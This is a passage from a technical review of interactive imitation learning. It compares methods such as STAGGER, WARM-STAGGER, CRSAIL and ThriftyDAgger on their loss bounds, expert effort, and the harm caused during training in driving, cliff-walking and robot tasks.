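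κ × H × log B / N.

We can compare the two methods with R = H = 1,000, log B = 20 and a budget of 100,000 labels, each requiring the same expert effort. This budget allows 100 demonstrations or 100,000 separate answers.

| Recovery cost κ | Bound on loss with cloning | Bound on loss with STAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 2 |
| 100 | 200 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200 |

Both calculations contain a factor of 0.2. With cloning, it limits the probability that a drive contains any disagreement. The learner may not recover for the rest of the drive after the first one, so the loss can be as large as R. With STAGGER, it limits the expected number of wrong actions per drive when the learner is driving. That count already includes any later errors, so each wrong action adds at most κ to the loss.

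The full formulas also contain constants and a term for the chance that the bound fails. At 95% confidence, the published cloning bound is about 1,900, which is more than the learner can lose. The simple learner that discards contradicted candidates has a bound of 230. STAGGER's bound is 2.6 when κ = 10 and 260 when κ = 1,000.

Interactive labels may also take longer to produce than demonstration labels. A driver produces five labels a second during a demonstration, but might need two seconds to judge a stored image. Each interactive label then takes ten times as long, so the same expert time yields only 10,000 of them. STAGGER's bound rises to 20 for κ = 10, still a tenth of cloning's, and to 200 for κ = 100, equal to cloning's. In general, STAGGER has the better bound only if an interactive label takes less than R/κ times as long as a demonstration label.

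### When one mistake is ruinous

The recovery cost κ is the largest loss in expected reward from one learner action, over all states, actions and steps. The loss from taking action a in state s is V(s) − Q(s, a), where V(s) is the reward the expert can expect from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward if the learner first takes a and the expert then continues.

Foster and colleagues define it in this order, but Li and Zhang print the condition as Q(s, a) − V(s) ≤ κ. That would be correct if Q and V were costs, but they are rewards here, so it limits how much *better* than the expert another action could be. Any optimal expert would then satisfy the condition with κ = 0, and the theorem would guarantee a perfect policy after a single label. The bound makes sense only if the condition is V(s) − Q(s, a) ≤ κ.

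When a single mistake can ruin a whole episode, κ is as large as R and the proven advantage of interaction disappears. Interaction could still help in that case, because both formulas are only upper bounds. Li and Zhang say that general lower bounds on the number of single labels are an open problem.

Because κ is a maximum, one cliff on the route raises it to R, even if the learner is rarely near the edge. For example, suppose one in 100 wrong actions happens beside the cliff and loses 1,000 in reward, while each of the others loses 10. With 0.2 wrong actions per drive, the average loss is about 4, which is small next to a maximum reward of 1,000, but the car goes over the cliff about once in 500 drives. Average reward is therefore a poor measure of safety when failures are rare and severe.

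### The driving that labels leave out

STAGGER needs a new episode for every label, so the learner may take up to H steps without supervision for each one. In the example, 100,000 labels require 100,000 drives. At 200 seconds each, that is 231 days of driving, or about half as much if each drive stops at the state the expert will label. The expert can record the 100 demonstrations for cloning in less than six hours. Li and Zhang assume that interaction with the environment uses no resources, which is reasonable only in a simulator.

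Their theorem also limits the harm during training, although they do not present it that way. The finished policy is a random choice among the training policies, so the average training drive has the same expected loss as a drive after training. At 0.2 wrong actions per drive, the limit for all 100,000 training drives is 20,000 wrong actions. If κ is 10, the total loss is at most 200,000, which equals the full reward of 200 drives. If any wrong action can wreck the car, up to 20,000 training drives could end in a wreck. In that case, cloning has the same bound on the finished policy's loss, and its learner does not drive during training.

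Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated robots, with trained networks as experts and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. It matched or beat cloning on several robots with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on a four-legged robot and a one-legged hopper. The theory covers only discrete actions, but the robots' motor commands are continuous. In one comparison with a budget of 1,200 labels, STAGGER needed 1,200 training episodes and up to 1.2 million learner steps, while cloning can get that many labels from little more than one demonstration. Li and Zhang report the policies' rewards but not how often the robots fell during training.

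In another experiment, the expert labeled every state of each training episode. On two of the robots, this took far more labels than STAGGER, because a poor early policy kept visiting unhelpful states until the episode ended. The difference was smaller on the two robots whose episodes end when they fall. A fall in a simulator can therefore reduce the number of labels needed by ending a bad episode, but a physical robot that falls might need repairs.

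A designer can reduce the number of training episodes by asking the expert about several states in each episode. Li and Zhang suggest this as a compromise and report that earlier work with 50 states per episode had comparable results. In the driving example, 50 labels per drive would reduce the number of drives from 100,000 to 2,000, although the theorem for STAGGER covers only one label per drive.

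### Demonstrations for the cliff edge

Starting with demonstrations can also reduce harm during training. WARM-STAGGER, also from Li and Zhang, first discards every candidate that contradicts a set of demonstrations, then runs STAGGER with the rest. Its bound is roughly the better of the bounds for the two kinds of data, although the cloning part can be worse by a factor of up to H.

The combination does much better than either method in a constructed task where the expert walks along a cliff edge and any wrong action there leads to a permanent fall. Occasionally, the environment moves the walker from the edge to a safe slope. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area that the expert never visits, and a learner that does not know the way out stays there for the rest of the episode.

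With cloning, the learner learns to walk along the edge but never sees the rest area. STAGGER's early policies fall off the edge, so it takes a long time to see enough of the route. WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from demonstrations and then needs only one expert answer in the rest area to learn the way out. This suits a designer who is worried about harm, because the expert demonstrates what to do where mistakes are fatal, and the learner experiments where it can recover.

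In a simulation with 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states and episodes of 100 steps, 800 demonstrated steps were enough for WARM-STAGGER to need far fewer labels than either method alone. But 800 steps may be too few for safety. Li and Zhang's analysis implies that after m demonstrated steps, the chance that a particular edge state is still missing from the demonstrations is at most about e^(−0.92m/200).

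| Demonstrated steps | Edge states still missing, on average |
|---|---|
| 200 | Up to 80 of 200 |
| 800 | Up to 5 of 200 |
| 3,200 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs has any |

If five states are missing and the learner guesses wrongly in them, it has a 2.5% chance of falling at each step on the edge. An average stay there lasts about 12 steps, so the chance of falling during one is roughly one in four. If the cliff were real, the designer would want the 3,200 steps, even if 800 were enough to save labels.

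WARM-STAGGER's advantage was smaller on the simulated robots. When all labels took the same expert effort, it did better than STAGGER on the four-legged robot and about as well on the others. When an interactive label took twice as much effort as a demonstrated one, a suitable mixture of the two gave the best results on all four robots.

### A limit on the number of mistakes

Another line of theory directly limits the number of mistakes a learner makes when it sees a correct demonstration after each attempt. Joshi and colleagues (2025) introduced a technique for this problem that uses a set of candidate reward functions. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) adapts the technique to a program that must produce valid strings of an unknown language. If there are M candidate languages, the program makes at most log₂ M mistakes.

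The same method works for a learner choosing actions if each candidate is a reward function that accepts some actions and rejects others:

1. Give every candidate a weight of 1.
2. Take the action accepted by candidates with the largest total weight.
3. After the expert's demonstration, discard every candidate that rejects the expert's action.
4. Double the weight of each remaining candidate that rejects the learner's action.

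The learner chose the action with the most support, so the candidates that accept only its action weigh at least as much as those that accept only the expert's. Step 3 removes the first group and step 4 doubles the weight of the second, so the total weight never rises above M. The true candidate's weight doubles with every mistake, so after k mistakes it is 2ᵏ. This cannot exceed M, so k is at most log₂ M. However long the run, the learner makes at most ten mistakes with 1,024 candidates and at most 28 with the 485 million candidates of the driving example.

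The expert's effort has no such limit, because the expert must give a demonstration after every attempt, including the correct ones. The learner does not find out which attempts were mistakes, since several actions may be acceptable in the same situation.

A program can still make a mistake after a long run without one. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of two languages that share a finite number of strings. The program can safely produce the shared strings, but when they run out it must guess which language is the true one. If the languages share a million strings, its only mistake may come after a million correct answers. They also prove that, with an infinite list of candidate languages, making fewer mistakes can mean making the last one later. The number of mistakes their method makes grows with the logarithm of the true language's position in the list. Any method that matches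 certain earlier guarantees on when the last mistake occurs may have to make a number of mistakes proportional to the position itself.

The limit on mistakes doesn't protect the learner if the first one is fatal. At the foggy fork, where one branch ends at a cliff, there are two candidates, so the learner makes at most log₂ 2 = 1 mistake, but that mistake takes it over the cliff. To avoid that mistake, the learner has to see the demonstration before it acts, as in Plaut and colleagues' method.

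### How strict a gate should be

A gate can prevent such mistakes by calling the expert earlier, but a very strict gate also keeps the learner away from states where it would learn to recover. For example, if a gate hands over control whenever the car is 10 centimetres from the middle of the lane, with a ditch 80 centimetres away, training is safe, but the data contain few states beyond 10 centimetres. If a gust later pushes the car 50 centimetres sideways, the learner has no labels for that position. A gate that waits until 50 centimetres would collect those labels, but the expert might react too late.

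The missing skill matters less if the gate stays in place after training, but the expert must then stay available for as long as the car is in use. This moves some of the expert's effort from training to operation.

In a pendulum experiment by Menda and colleagues, a stricter threshold for the discrepancy rule reduced failures but slowed learning. They measured learning by the share of starting states from which the learner could balance the pendulum alone.

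The doubt rule did better on both counts, so a signal that better identifies when the learner needs help can improve both safety and learning. Making the gate stricter while keeping the same signal may improve safety but reduce learning.

In the test with the simulated running robot, the result is the learner's total reward over all seven rounds of training, so it reflects how fast the learner improved as well as how good it was at the end. The expert labelled every state in both tests, so the results show how strictness affects harm and learning, but not how it affects the amount of work the expert must do.

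Firouzkouhi and colleagues varied α, the setting that determines how often CRSAIL asks for labels. They recorded labels and results but not failures during training. The table shows their figures for a robot arm that pushes an object, starting with 5,000 labelled states. The third column averages only the runs that reached expert level.

| α | Runs that reached expert level | New labels needed to reach it | New labels in the whole run |
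|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 of 5 | 154 | 193 |
| 0.70 | 5 of 5 | 146 | 260 |
| 0.90 | 5 of 5 | 213 | 448 |
| 0.99 | 5 of 5 | 294 | 1,226 |

At high settings, most of the extra labels came after the learner had reached expert level. Each setting had only five runs, so the point where success becomes reliable is uncertain. At α = 0.8 and 10,000 initial states, for example, three of the five runs succeeded.

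CRSAIL queries the expert only after an episode ends, so an extra label can make only later episodes safer. All settings also ran for the same 2,000 steps, so unlike with STAGGER, using fewer labels did not mean more driving without supervision.

The number of labels alone is also a poor guide to final performance. In the same task, ThriftyDAgger collected about 1,300 new labels whatever the size of the initial data set. All five runs reached expert level with 1,000 initial states, but only one of five did with 20,000. This may be because the new labels made up a much smaller share of the larger data set.

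### What the experiments count

The main results for each method rarely cover expert effort, training-time harm and the quality of the trained policy together.

| Method | Expert effort | Harm during training | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Labels | Not counted | Laps and damage |
| EnsembleDAgger | Not counted | Failures or lost reward | Skill or reward |
| LazyDAgger | Actions and changes of control | Not counted | Reward |
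| ThriftyDAgger | Actions and takeovers | Unfinished episodes | Success rate |
| HG-DAgger, road tests | Labels | Not counted | Collisions and road departures |
| HACO | Steps under human control | Collisions | Success rate |
| Learned vetoes in Atari games | Hours of watching | Forbidden events | Game performance |
| SABRE | Labels | Unsafe actions | Reward |
| CRSAIL | Labels | Not counted | Reward |
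| STAGGER | Labels | Not counted | Reward |

Even the rows with all three entries are hard to compare, because an unfinished episode may do no damage while a collision may destroy the machine.

ThriftyDAgger's ring task gives a rough estimate, for one case, of how much expert effort it took to avoid failures. With the novelty test alone, the expert took 936 actions and nine training episodes failed. With HG-DAgger, where a human expert watched throughout, the expert took 1,705 actions and no episode failed. That is about 85 extra actions per avoided failure, or about 1,000 steps if every step of watching counts as effort.

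More expert actions did not always reduce harm. Adding ThriftyDAgger's risk test more than quadrupled the number of expert actions without reducing failures. These comparisons are between different methods, so they cannot show how much expert effort a stricter setting of any one gate would have required.

To measure how much expert effort safety requires, an experimenter would run the same gate at several settings and record all three outcomes each time. Some of the missing data would be easy to collect. In CRSAIL's pendulum task, an episode ends after 1,000 steps or when the pendulum falls. A training run of 15,000 steps has 15 episodes if the pendulum never falls and 150 if it falls after 100 steps on average, so the number of episodes alone would give a good idea of how often it fell.

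Rare failures take much longer to measure. An experimenter needs about 2,300 independent episodes at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level. Across both settings, about 70 episodes would end in failure.
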